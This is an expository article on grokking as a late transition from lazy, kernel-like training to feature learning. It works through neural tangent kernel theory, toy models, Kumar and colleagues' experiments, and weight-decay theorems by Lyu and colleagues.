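# Grokking as a late change from lazy training to feature learning

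## Grokking, kernels and the lazy and rich regimes

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but begins to get new examples right only much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this delay occurs because the network at first behaves like a kernel method, a simpler kind of model whose features stay fixed, and only later learns features that suit the task. Researchers call the early mode of training lazy and the later one rich.

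### The first report

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "grokking" in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number from 0 to 96 that leaves remainder x when multiplied by y and divided by 97. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its numerical value. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. They trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest.

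Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the held-out half showed very little sign of generalization until about step 100,000 and reached the training level only near step 1,000,000, after roughly a thousand times as many steps. The loss on the held-out equations, a finer measure than accuracy, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

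The time to generalization depended strongly on the amount of training data. On a harder table, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when 25–30% of the table was available for training, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy moved more or less together. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions, yet the million-step run on division used none. Any account of grokking therefore has to be consistent with both the large benefit of weight decay and the occurrence of grokking without it.

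### Training, and kernel regression

A network is a function f(w, x) of an input x and a long list of adjustable numbers w, its weights. The training loss measures how far the outputs lie from the labels y on the n training examples. With squared loss it is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The test loss is the same quantity measured on examples the network never trains on. Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. When the steps are very small, the weights approximately follow a smooth curve given by dw/dt = −∇L(w). This limit is called gradient flow and is easier to analyse. Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, which pulls them toward zero.

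Kernel regression predicts from the similarity between inputs, which is measured by a kernel K(x, x′). The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), with coefficients cᵢ chosen so that the predictions match the training labels. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x) whose inner product gives the similarity, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Kernel regression is therefore equivalent to fitting a linear model in those features and choosing the exact fit with the smallest weights. The features are fixed before any data are seen, and training does not change them.

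### How a network becomes a kernel method

Near its initial weights w₀, a network is approximately linear in the weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output at x would change if each weight moved a little. In the approximation it plays the part of the feature list φ(x). The function can still bend in complicated ways as x varies; only its dependence on w is linear. The matching kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*:

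K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x)·∇f(w, x′).

Its role in training follows from the chain rule. Under gradient flow the weights move by dw/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(w, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ). The output at any input x, seen in training or not, then changes at the rate ∇f(w, x)·dw/dt, which is

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

An error on one training example thus shifts the prediction at x in proportion to the similarity between that example and x. The equation is exact for any differentiable network trained this way, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives it in three lines. According to the notes, the equation is hard to use directly because K depends on all the weights, so it changes during training and varies with their random initial values.

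If K stays fixed, the errors on the training set obey a linear equation. The error along each eigenvector of the n × n matrix of kernel values shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is the eigenvalue, so the network fits directions with larger μ faster. If the output starts at zero and every μ is positive, training ends at the kernel solution, which is the predictor that kernel regression with the initial NTK would produce. In Kumar and colleagues' geometric description, the weights can move only within the flat space through w₀ that the initial gradients span, and they stop at a point in that space that fits the data.

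*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines learning as lazy when the NTK is constant and rich when it is not, though in real networks the distinction is a matter of degree.

Neither regime always generalizes better. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training but only 61.7% when forced to train lazily. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) found that fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training, while convolutional networks, a type often used for images, did better when they learned features. A late switch to rich training therefore improves performance on new data only if feature learning suits the task.

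### What makes training lazy

Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that covers the known cases. Take one small gradient step. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the gradients ∇f change. For squared loss this holds whenever

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖² ≪ 1,

where f₀ is the initial output, ∇f₀ its slope in the weights and ∇²f₀ its curvature. A small κ means that the network can reach the labels before the curvature comes into play. The condition is sufficient, and training can also turn out lazy without it.

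Multiplying the output by a factor α scales its slope and curvature equally, so κ falls as 1/α. Geiger and colleagues explain that the output must change by an amount of order one to fit the labels, and each unit of weight movement now changes it α times as much, so the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The initial output must not grow with α, so experimenters usually subtract it and train α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)]. Kumar and colleagues also divide the learning rate by α², because a large α would otherwise speed up all of training. These adjustments matter because the effects of α can be confounded with those of other training settings, as *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports.

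Larger initial weights have much the same effect. In a network of q layers without bias terms and with rectified linear units (which pass positive inputs and block negative ones), multiplying all weights by σ multiplies the output by σ^q. The initialization scale σ therefore acts like an output scale of σ^q, again provided the initial output stays bounded. For two layers, training should depend on the product σ²α, and Kumar and colleagues found that both weight movement and final test loss did.

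Widening a network spreads the task over more neurons, so each one needs to change only slightly. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide, the NTK converges to a fixed kernel at initialization and stays constant throughout training. The result is exact only in the limit, though Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found close agreement at practical sizes. The result also depends on how the sum of the neurons' outputs is scaled. For two-layer networks with m hidden neurons, Chizat and colleagues show that κ goes to zero as m grows if the sum is scaled by 1/√m. If it is scaled by 1/m, networks can keep learning features however wide they are.

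When the initial output is zero, ‖f₀ − y‖ equals ‖y‖, so dividing the labels by ten also divides κ by ten. Smaller labels put the target closer to the initial output, so the network reaches it before its gradients change much.

To find out how lazy a given run was, researchers compare the network before and after. One measure is the relative weight movement, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖. Another is the change in the NTK on a set of inputs, either as a fraction of its initial size or as the distance

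1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖‖K₂‖)

between the kernel matrices at two moments, a formula that *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) takes from earlier work on grokking. This distance registers a change in the pattern of similarities but is blind to a kernel that merely grows, so two studies may disagree about the same network because they measured different things. A cruder check, from Chizat and colleagues, is the share of rectified linear units that respond to the same inputs after training as before. Close to 100%, it strongly suggests that the network has acted as its linear approximation.

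### An example with two weights

The model f = u² − v² is small enough to solve by hand and shows both regimes. Its two weights, u and v, both start at σ, so its initial output is zero. It is trained on one example with label y and loss ½(f − y)². Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse the version with a pair of weights for every input coordinate, and write α for σ.

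Gradient flow gives

du/dt = −2u(f − y) and dv/dt = +2v(f − y).

The product uv then changes at the rate −2uv(f − y) + 2uv(f − y) = 0, so it keeps its initial value σ² for ever. The gradient of f is (2u, −2v), and the NTK, here a single number, is its squared length, 4(u² + v²). At the start that is 8σ². At the end u² − v² = y while uv is still σ², and since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², the final NTK is 4√(y² + 4σ⁴). The criterion κ works out at |y|/(4σ²), and the NTK grows by a factor of √(1 + 4κ²). For y = 1:

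| σ | κ | NTK at start | NTK at end | Change in NTK | Relative weight movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.08 | 4.0 | about 50-fold | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 8.94 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 800 | 800.01 | about 0.001% | 0.0025 |

At σ = 10 the model is effectively a kernel method. At σ = 0.1, u grows tenfold, v shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the kernel ends up fifty times as large. The label enters only through y/σ², so a small label has the same effect as a large σ.

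Substituting a = u − v and b = u + v makes the same model look more like a network, since f becomes ab, an input weight times an output weight. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that gradient flow on such a product conserves a² − b², which equals −4uv in the old variables. The start u = v = σ corresponds to a = 0 and b = 2σ, so a large σ means very unequal layers. Training then fits the data mostly by changing a, while b hardly moves, so ab is nearly linear in a. Laziness therefore depends on the imbalance between layers as well as the overall size of the weights.

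With a single example there is nothing to generalize to. With many coordinates and fewer examples than coordinates, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and σ determines which one training finds. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for large σ training finds the kernel solution, which is the linear predictor with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. They also prove that for small σ it finds the predictor whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, meaning that it uses few coordinates. A σ that grows polynomially with the desired accuracy is enough to reach the kernel solution, whereas their guarantee for the sparse solution requires σ to be exponentially small.

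Grokking does not occur at either end of this range. When σ is small, the features change while the model is fitting, so there is no delay. When σ is large, training stops at the kernel solution with the features unchanged, because both derivatives vanish as the error f − y goes to zero. Chizat and colleagues prove a more general result for overparameterized models with squared loss and zero initial output. They show that the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models stays of order 1/α however long training lasts.

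The account must therefore explain why a network leaves the kernel solution or never reaches it. Kumar and colleagues' model, a two-layer network learning a quadratic function, has no weight decay and a moderate α, and its features start to align with the task before the fit is complete. Weight decay can also make a network leave the kernel solution. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight decay leaves a small error after the fit, which keeps changing the NTK. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never quite reaches zero, so the gradient keeps changing a network even after it has 100% training accuracy. Kumar and colleagues note that this can eventually move the network away from its linear approximation.

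### Crossover or phase transition

In statistical physics, a crossover is a change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. A phase transition is a change that becomes singular in the limit of infinite size, meaning that some quantity, or one of its derivatives, jumps at a definite value of the setting that drives the change. Finite systems generally change smoothly, so a single steep curve isn't enough to distinguish the two, and one has to check whether the curve keeps getting steeper as the width, the input dimension d or the number of examples n increases. In the two-weight model, the growth factor √(1 + 4κ²) varies smoothly with σ, so the passage from lazy to rich is a crossover. Geiger and colleagues also use the word "crossover" for the boundary they found by varying α over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths. This boundary lies at an α proportional to one over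 the square root of the width. Whether a change is abrupt over training time is a separate question. Pracher and colleagues point out that a predicted label flips only when the correct label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels. If many test examples flip at about the same time, smooth growth in the features will look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

### The claim

According to Kumar and colleagues, a network that starts in the lazy regime first fits its training data with roughly the features it had at initialization. It therefore moves toward a kernel solution, which predicts new data badly when the leading directions of the initial NTK match the labels poorly. The features then adapt to the task, and the test loss falls long after the training loss did. The initialization scale σ or the output scale α controls the length of this delay, provided that the training set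 is large enough for a feature-learning network to generalize but not so large that training and test loss fall together from the start.

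## Why the early kernel fit fails on new data

Kumar and colleagues use a model simple enough for explicit formulas to show why the kernel solution can predict new data badly. The model groks under plain gradient descent with squared loss and no weight decay, so its delay in generalizing cannot be caused by a weight penalty or a special optimizer.

### A target with one hidden direction

Each input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d, so ‖x‖² is close to 1. The label depends on a single direction β in the input space:

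y(x) = ½(β·x)².

The network has one hidden layer of m neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, w_m:

f(w, x) = (α/m) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Here α is the output scale, and ε sets how strongly a neuron responds to the square of its input. The output weights stay fixed at 1, although Kumar and colleagues found that grokking also occurs when these weights are trained. The target is purely quadratic, but the neurons are nearly linear when ε is small, so the task is hard to learn with the initial features.

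Because φ is a quadratic function, the output depends on the weights only through two averages, w̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ and M = (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ:

f = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

The vector w̄ fixes the linear part of the output and the d × d matrix M fixes the quadratic part. In a wide network at initialization, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix, which means that the neurons point equally in all directions. The test loss is zero when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε). Every neuron then lies along the line through β, and the two sides balance. Feature learning in this model is the change of M from a matrix with no preferred direction into one concentrated on β. (When experimenters subtract the initial output, the same formulas hold for the changes in w̄ and M since initialization.)

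### What the initial kernel can learn

The gradient of f with respect to wᵢ is (α/m)(1 + ε wᵢ·x)x. Summing the inner products over the neurons, and dropping the constant α²/m, gives the NTK:

K(x, x′) = (x·x′)[1 + ε w̄·(x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′].

Setting w̄ = 0 and M = I gives the kernel at initialization:

K₀(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

A function ψ has eigenvalue μ under this kernel if the average of K₀(x, x′)ψ(x) over the inputs x equals μψ(x′). For a linear function, ψ = xⱼ, the quadratic part of the kernel averages to zero by symmetry. The linear part averages to x′ⱼ/d, so μ = 1/d. For a product of two different coordinates, ψ = xⱼxₖ, the linear part averages to zero. The quadratic part averages to 2ε²x′ⱼx′ₖ/d², where the factor of 2 comes from the two possible orders of the coordinates, so μ = 2ε²/d².

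The paper's main text gives this second eigenvalue as 2ε/d², but the derivation in its appendix gives 2ε²/d², which matches the calculation above. All figures below use the appendix value.

One quadratic function is an exception. The squared length ‖x‖² has the much larger eigenvalue (ε²/d)(1 + 2/d), because it collects the contributions of all d coordinates. It matters because the target contains some of it:

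y = ½‖x‖² + ½[(β·x)² − ‖x‖²].

This split assumes ‖β‖² = d, which gives β·x unit variance. The mean squared label is then ¾, of which the length part supplies about ¼ and the part that depends on direction about ½. For d = 100 and ε = 0.5:

| Functions of x | How many | Eigenvalue | Share of the target's mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Squared length | 1 | 0.00255 | about one third |
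| All other quadratic functions | 5,049 | 0.00005 | about two thirds |

Kernel regression needs on the order of 1/μ examples to learn a component with eigenvalue μ. For the part of the target that depends on β, that is d²/(2ε²), or 20,000 examples (10,000 with the eigenvalue in the main text). This estimate is rough, since an exact kernel fit to noise-free labels would recover the target once n reached 5,150, the number of features in the kernel, whatever the value of ε. Both figures grow as d² because the initial kernel treats all directions alike, so kernel regression has to determine a separate coefficient for each of about d²/2 quadratic functions.

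A network that adapts its features needs to learn only the d components of β. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which two-layer networks learn such targets from a number of examples proportional to d, and a result in which learning takes about d log d steps with a fresh example at each step. For d = 100, feature learning therefore needs on the order of 100 examples, up to logarithmic factors. Between roughly 100 and 20,000 examples, it can succeed where the kernel solution fails, and grokking is possible if the features change late. For a polynomial target of degree k, the same argument gives a range from d to dᵏ examples.

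A kernel fit can reach zero training loss inside this range because it can fit each label almost separately. At ε = 0.5, the quadratic part of the kernel gives an example a similarity of about 0.25 to itself and about 0.0025 to another random example. Fitting one training label therefore hardly changes the predictions on other examples.

Kernel-task alignment puts a number on the mismatch for any dataset. With K₀ now standing for the matrix of kernel values and y for the vector of labels, Kumar and colleagues use

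yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖_F ‖y‖²),

where ‖K₀‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is close to 1 when the labels lie along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue dominates all others, and close to 0 when they lie along directions with small eigenvalues. Averaged over the input distribution in the example above, it is about 0.009, and nearly all of that comes from the squared length.

### The test loss in three parts

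The difference between output and label is a linear function plus a quadratic one, so its mean square over Gaussian inputs has an exact formula:

test loss = ¼(‖β‖²/d − αε Tr M/d)² + (1/2d²)‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²_F + (α²/d)‖w̄‖².

The term with the trace Tr M is a size error, which disappears when the quadratic part of the output has the right overall magnitude. The term with αεM − ββᵀ is a direction error, which disappears only when M is concentrated on β. The term with w̄ is a linear error. The target has no linear part, so any linear part in the output adds to the test loss. If the output starts at zero, the three errors start at about ¼, ½ and 0.

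The linear error is the one that grows early. Over the whole input distribution, the labels have no correlation with any linear function, but in a finite sample they have some by chance. Linear functions have the largest eigenvalues, so training fits these chance correlations first. A linear function has d free coefficients, so it can fit the training labels completely when n is at most d, but can account for only about d/n of their variation when n is much larger than d. The fit lowers the training loss and raises the test loss, which can climb above ¾, the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

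Kumar and colleagues tracked all three errors through a grokking run. The linear error rose and produced an early peak in the test loss. Around epochs 1,000 to 2,000, the neurons began to align with β, the direction error fell, and the linear error shrank as the weight vectors came to cancel on average. The test loss then dropped, well after the training loss had fallen. The same sequence appeared when they also trained the output weights.

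This decomposition is stronger evidence than the loss curves alone, because it shows which part of the output causes the bad predictions and when the features correct it. Unlike the accuracy curves in the first report on grokking, the test loss in this model rises and falls over a few thousand epochs, and some error can remain at the end. Kumar and colleagues call this grokking in the loss.

### Why the features move without weight decay

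Without weight decay, the features have to change before the training error reaches zero. Writing r = y − f for the error on a training example, the weights of each neuron change at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (α/m)[Σ r x + ε(Σ r xxᵀ)wᵢ],

where both sums run over the training set. The sum Σ r x is identical for all neurons, so it shifts w̄ and produces the linear fit. The matrix Σ r xxᵀ stretches each weight vector more in some directions than in others, and this changes M.

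Early in training r is close to y, and with enough examples the matrix is close to its average, n[I/(2d) + ββᵀ/d²]. This average has eigenvalue 3n/(2d) along β and n/(2d) in every perpendicular direction. Each neuron's component along β therefore grows exponentially, at three times the rate of its other components, as long as the errors last. With too few examples, random variation in the sum obscures the β direction, which is why feature learning also needs n to be at least of order d.

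The errors last because the kernel fits this target slowly. For d = 100, ε = 0.5 and n = 1,000, which is within the range for grokking, the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of kernel values has about 100 eigenvalues near 10, which correspond to the linear functions. Nearly all the others average about 0.25, so errors in those directions shrink around forty times more slowly. Most of the label vector lies in these slow directions, so the training loss can fall substantially while the remaining errors keep stretching the neurons toward β.

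There is a second reason that the network cannot simply stay lazy. In a linear model, the smallest movement of the weights that fits the labels exactly has squared length

‖w − w₀‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Each component of the labels along a kernel eigenvector adds its square divided by the eigenvalue to the squared distance the weights must move, so labels along directions with small eigenvalues require a large movement. Kumar and colleagues use this quantity to measure how difficult a task is for the initial kernel. They point out that lazy training on a very difficult task violates its own assumption, because the weights must move far from w₀ and the linear approximation holds only near it.

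In the example, yᵀK₀⁻¹y is roughly 2,000. Once we restore the constant α²/m in the kernel, the linear approximation implies that the weights move about 4.5/α times their initial length. At α = 1 they would have to move more than four times that length, so the approximation fails before the fit is complete. At α = 100 they would move about 4.5% of it, and the network could reach the kernel solution with its features almost unchanged.

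In Kumar and colleagues' own run, the weight norm increased throughout. The alignment of the NTK with the labels also increased, but stayed between about 0.012 and 0.020. The rising norm contradicts explanations in which generalization cannot happen until the weights shrink. The norm also grew during grokking in their modular addition task, where a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons learned a + b modulo 23 from 90% of the 529 pairs, again with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

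Without weight decay, the delay can be modest. In one such run on modular addition, Kumar and colleagues report perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs and generalization at around 3,000 to 4,000. That is a factor of two at most, compared with about a thousand in Power and colleagues' best-known run. The experiment shows that grokking can occur without weight decay, but not that this mechanism produces the longest delays. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that the change from lazy to rich training tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds that, in the model it analyses, delayed generalization can persist without weight decay, and regularization determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance.

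### How the output scale lengthens the delay

Dividing the learning rate by α² turns the prefactor α/m in the equation for dwᵢ/dt into 1/(αm). The weights then move at a speed proportional to 1/α, while the output initially changes at the same speed for every α.

The training loss begins to fall on the same schedule in every run, but the features change more slowly as α grows. The neurons stretch along β at a rate proportional to ε/α, so if the errors stayed the same, raising α from 1 to 10 would make the stretching take ten times as long. But the kernel fit keeps reducing the errors. If α is very large, they vanish before the neurons have turned toward β, and training ends at the kernel solution. Grokking without weight decay therefore requires an α large enough to separate the kernel fit from feature learning, but small enough for feature learning to finish.

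A very small α can also delay learning, but this isn't grokking. Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues analysed the same model in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024). They show that for small α and plentiful data, the training and test losses both begin to fall at about

t ≈ (2/3ε) ln(1/(αA₀)),

where A₀ is the initial alignment of the neurons with β. The factor 3ε/2 is the exponential growth rate along β in their units of time. Before that time, the output is simply too small to fit anything. Since A₀ is of order 1/√d for random weights, the wait grows only as the logarithm of d.

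### Experiments that vary scale, alignment and data

Kumar and colleagues varied α from 1/32 to 16 with ε fixed. Increasing α continuously lengthened the delay between the drop in training loss and the drop in test loss. At small α the delay disappeared. At the largest values the final test loss was poor, as expected if the network approaches regression with its initial kernel. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 had the same effect on the modular addition network. Similar sweeps on images of handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer also changed the delay.

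Nam and colleagues conclude from these sweeps that grokking results from a badly chosen initialization. They propose starting the network in the rich regime instead of training it until it gets there. A smaller α, larger labels or smaller inputs would achieve this.

In a second sweep, Kumar and colleagues varied ε from ¼ to 4. Small values, which make the initial kernel weak on quadratic functions, led to long delays before the test loss fell, while large values made it fall almost immediately. Networks with smaller ε also ended with a lower test loss. Kumar and colleagues argue that a badly aligned kernel makes the linear approximation break down, so the network has to learn features and ends up with better ones. When they varied both parameters together, the delay was longest, at about 6,000 epochs, for lazy networks with poor initial alignment. With some combinations, the networks never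 generalized well.

Changing ε also changes the size of the quadratic part of the output and, by the rate ε/α above, how fast the neurons turn toward β, so the sweep over ε does not isolate alignment. In a cleaner experiment, Kumar and colleagues used the same network and changed only the labels. They computed the eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix on Gaussian data, ordered them from largest to smallest eigenvalue, and used individual eigenvectors as the labels.

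| Labels | Initial alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1st eigenvector | High | Training and test loss fall together |
| 70th eigenvector | Low | Test loss falls late |
| 100th eigenvector | Lower still | The network does not generalize |

Eigenvectors normally have unit length, so the three tasks should differ in direction but not in label size, which would itself affect how lazy the training is. The result supports the claim that alignment controls whether the kernel fit is useful. It also shows that poor alignment alone doesn't produce grokking, since the 100th eigenvector was too hard for the amount of data available. As the amount of data increased, the network generalized on harder eigenvectors too, at first after a delay and then without one. But if the eigenvector's index rises along with the number of examples, the network still can't generalize on some tasks.

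They also raised the alignment by mixing some of the solution into the initial weights. In the polynomial task, the test loss rose before it fell when the initial weights were fully random, but this rise disappeared when the weights were 20% solution and 80% random values. The mixture also lowers the initial loss a little, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with eigenvectors.

Kumar and colleagues varied the dataset size, training on 50, 120 and 500 examples of the polynomial task, and decomposed the test loss each time. With 50 examples, the network fitted its data largely with linear functions and did worse than chance on new inputs, and the linear error persisted. With 120, the linear error rose and later fell, which produced a grokking curve. With 500, the linear error stayed low throughout, and the training and test losses fell together. These results agree with the estimate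 that chance correlations let a linear function account for about d/n of the labels' variation. The paper doesn't state the input dimension or the width for these runs, so we can't tell where the three sizes fall between d and d².

Bordelon and colleagues derive the effect of data size with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the equations for all the weights by a few equations for their typical behaviour. They let d and n go to infinity together at a fixed ratio γ = n/d, with the number of neurons held constant. The gap between test and training loss is then

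test loss − training loss ≈ (2α/(γm)) Σᵢⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rᵢⱼ(t, s)Cᵢⱼ(t, s) ds,

with corrections of order 1/γ². Here R measures how strongly a small push on the weights at time s still affects them at time t, and C measures the correlation between the error signals at the two times. The gap accumulates because training uses the same examples repeatedly. It vanishes as γ goes to infinity, since training then resembles learning from a stream of fresh examples.

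In experiments on networks of two neurons at d = 3,500, with 15 to 30 examples per dimension and ten random datasets, the theory's predicted alignment with β matched the results well. The prediction for unlimited data did not match them. At 15 examples per dimension, a gap opened as α rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹. The gap was sensitive to the exact ratio of examples to dimensions, even though these runs used far fewer than the d² examples that a kernel would need.

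The results extend beyond quadratic targets with one hidden direction. Kumar and colleagues also saw grokking with targets that depend on several directions, and with polynomials of degree three and four when they changed the activation to match and supplied more data. Adding momentum to gradient descent made the curves bumpier but did not change the order of events.

### Three conditions and what remains unproved

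Kumar and colleagues conclude from these results that grokking arises when poor initial alignment, an intermediate amount of data and a lazy start occur together. They support this conclusion with calculations and experiments but do not prove a theorem that specifies when grokking must occur. The eigenvalue calculation describes the kernel at initialization, and the loss decomposition holds at any moment for given values of w̄ and M. Neither determines how w̄ and M will move over a full run in the intermediate range of α, where the kernel fit and the stretching along β happen at the same time and affect each other through the remaining errors. Kumar and colleagues say they have not precisely characterized the sample size or the training time at which a network passes from memorization to generalization.

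The mean-field analysis predicts whole loss curves, but only through equations that have to be solved numerically. Its explicit formulas give the size of the gap when there is plenty of data and the time when learning starts if α is small. They don't give the length of the delay for a lazy network, which defines grokking. Kumar and colleagues included the analysis in the November 2023 version of their paper, removed it from the final version, and published it separately with Bordelon as first author.

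*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), a later paper on a related model, divides the training of a two-layer network with weight decay into a lazy stage, a stage in which neurons learn features independently, and a stage in which they interact. Like the earlier work, it does not derive how long the network takes to move from one stage to the next.

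## How weight decay moves a network off the kernel solution

With squared loss and no weight decay, a network with a very large initialization scale σ stops at the kernel solution. Weight decay prevents this stop. It keeps shrinking the weights after the network has fitted its data, and at a small enough scale the network can't hold the fit without changing its features. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that this happens in a broad class of networks. They also give the time at which the kernel solution gives way, in the limit of large σ and small weight decay λ:

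t ≈ (log σ)/λ,

where log is the natural logarithm.

### How the fit survives while the weights shrink

The theorems concern homogeneous networks. In such a network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cw, x) = c^q f(w, x).

A network of q layers with rectified linear units and no bias terms has this property. Training starts at w = σω, where ω is a fixed vector at which the output is zero for every input. Gradient flow with weight decay then moves the weights by

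dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw.

If the loss had no gradient, the weights would keep their direction and shrink to σe^(−λt) times ω. Call this shrinking factor the effective scale, a = σe^(−λt), and write the actual weights as

w = a(ω + δ),

so that δ records how far the fit has turned the weights away from their initial direction. Homogeneity, together with f(ω, x) = 0, gives

f(w, x) = a^q f(ω + δ, x) ≈ a^q ∇f(ω, x)·δ.

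While a is large, a^q amplifies δ so much that a tiny δ is enough to reach the labels. For labels of order one, δ must have size about a^(−q). With q = 2 and σ = 100, that is about 0.0001 at the start. After weight decay shrinks the weights tenfold, a is 10 and δ must be about 0.01. At a = 1, δ is of order one and the linear approximation no longer holds.

With h = a^q δ, the approximation becomes f ≈ ∇f(ω, x)·h, a linear model in the features of the initial NTK. Weight decay shrinks h at the rate qλ because the factor a^q decreases. The outputs then move toward zero, which creates small training errors, and the gradients of those errors counteract this shrinkage. In the regression case, Lyu and colleagues bound the training loss in this phase by a quantity of order λ²/a^(4(q−1)), so a small λ keeps the fit almost exact. They also show that h stays close to the space spanned by the initial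 gradients of the training examples. The predictor therefore matches the kernel solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest h.

This is an unusual form of lazy training, because the weights can lose 99% of their length while the predictions remain those of the kernel solution. The relative weight movement would then be close to 1, which would be a misleading sign that the features had changed. The NTK also shrinks, but its pattern of similarities stays the same, so the distance between kernel matrices, which ignores their overall size, stays near zero until the features change.

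Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ gives the same conclusion. For the model with two weights, κ was |y|/(4σ²). Replacing σ with a gives |y|/(4a²), which starts far below 1, grows as e^(2λt), and passes 1 when a falls to about √|y|/2. Weight decay thus slowly undoes the large initialization that made the network lazy.

### What the theorems guarantee

Lyu and colleagues let σ go to infinity while λ shrinks as a fixed power of 1/σ. They study regression with squared loss and binary classification (y = ±1) with the exponential loss e^(−yf), which behaves like cross-entropy once the examples are well classified. The constant c below can be any fixed number between 0 and 1.

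| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the initial gradients ∇f(ω, xᵢ) | Linearly independent | A linear classifier can separate the two classes |
| Predictor at time (1 − c)(log σ)/λ | Exact kernel fit with the smallest h | Kernel classifier with the largest margin |
| Condition met at some time between (log σ)/λ and (1 + c)(log σ)/λ | First-order conditions for the smallest ‖w‖² with f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ | First-order conditions for the smallest ‖w‖² with yᵢf(w, xᵢ) ≥ 1 |

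The margin of a linear classifier with a weight vector of length one is the smallest value, over the training examples, of yᵢ times the classifier's output. In classification, the outputs keep growing as λ falls. The theorem therefore compares them with the kernel classifier only after dividing them by a common factor, and the late result concerns only the direction of the weights.

The two times lie on either side of the point where the effective scale a reaches 1. As σ goes to infinity, a = σ^c at time (1 − c)(log σ)/λ also goes to infinity, while a = σ^(−c) at time (1 + c)(log σ)/λ goes to zero. For classification the change starts slightly earlier, because the exponential loss increases the outputs to about log(1/λ). On their poster for the paper, Lyu and colleagues say the kernel phase ends when the length of the weights has fallen to the order of (log 1/λ)^(1/q). This correction is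 small compared with the time the weights take to shrink from σ.

The argument for the late phase is short enough to follow. When the regression kernel phase ends, the loss including the weight penalty is already of order λ. Gradient flow can only lower it, and the total drop equals the squared length of its gradient added up over time. If training continues for a further c(log σ)/λ, the squared gradient must therefore fall to the order of λ²/(c log σ) at some moment. The gradient is then much smaller than the pull of weight decay, λw. That is possible only if the gradients of the small remaining training errors almost cancel the pull, which means that

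w ≈ Σᵢ νᵢ∇f(w, xᵢ)

for some numbers νᵢ. This is the first-order condition for regression, and the classification version adds conditions on the signs of the νᵢ. At such a point, no small movement that preserves the fit can shorten the weights to first order.

Every minimum-norm solution that meets standard regularity conditions satisfies this equation, but other points can too, and Lyu and colleagues do not prove that the network reaches a global optimum. Their result also holds only at selected times within the window and does not show that the weights stay near the point they reach. Because the gradient falls below λ only by a factor of order √(log σ), the guarantee tightens very slowly as σ grows. For σ = 100, √(log σ) is about 2.1, so ordinary networks only loosely resemble the limit the theorem describes.

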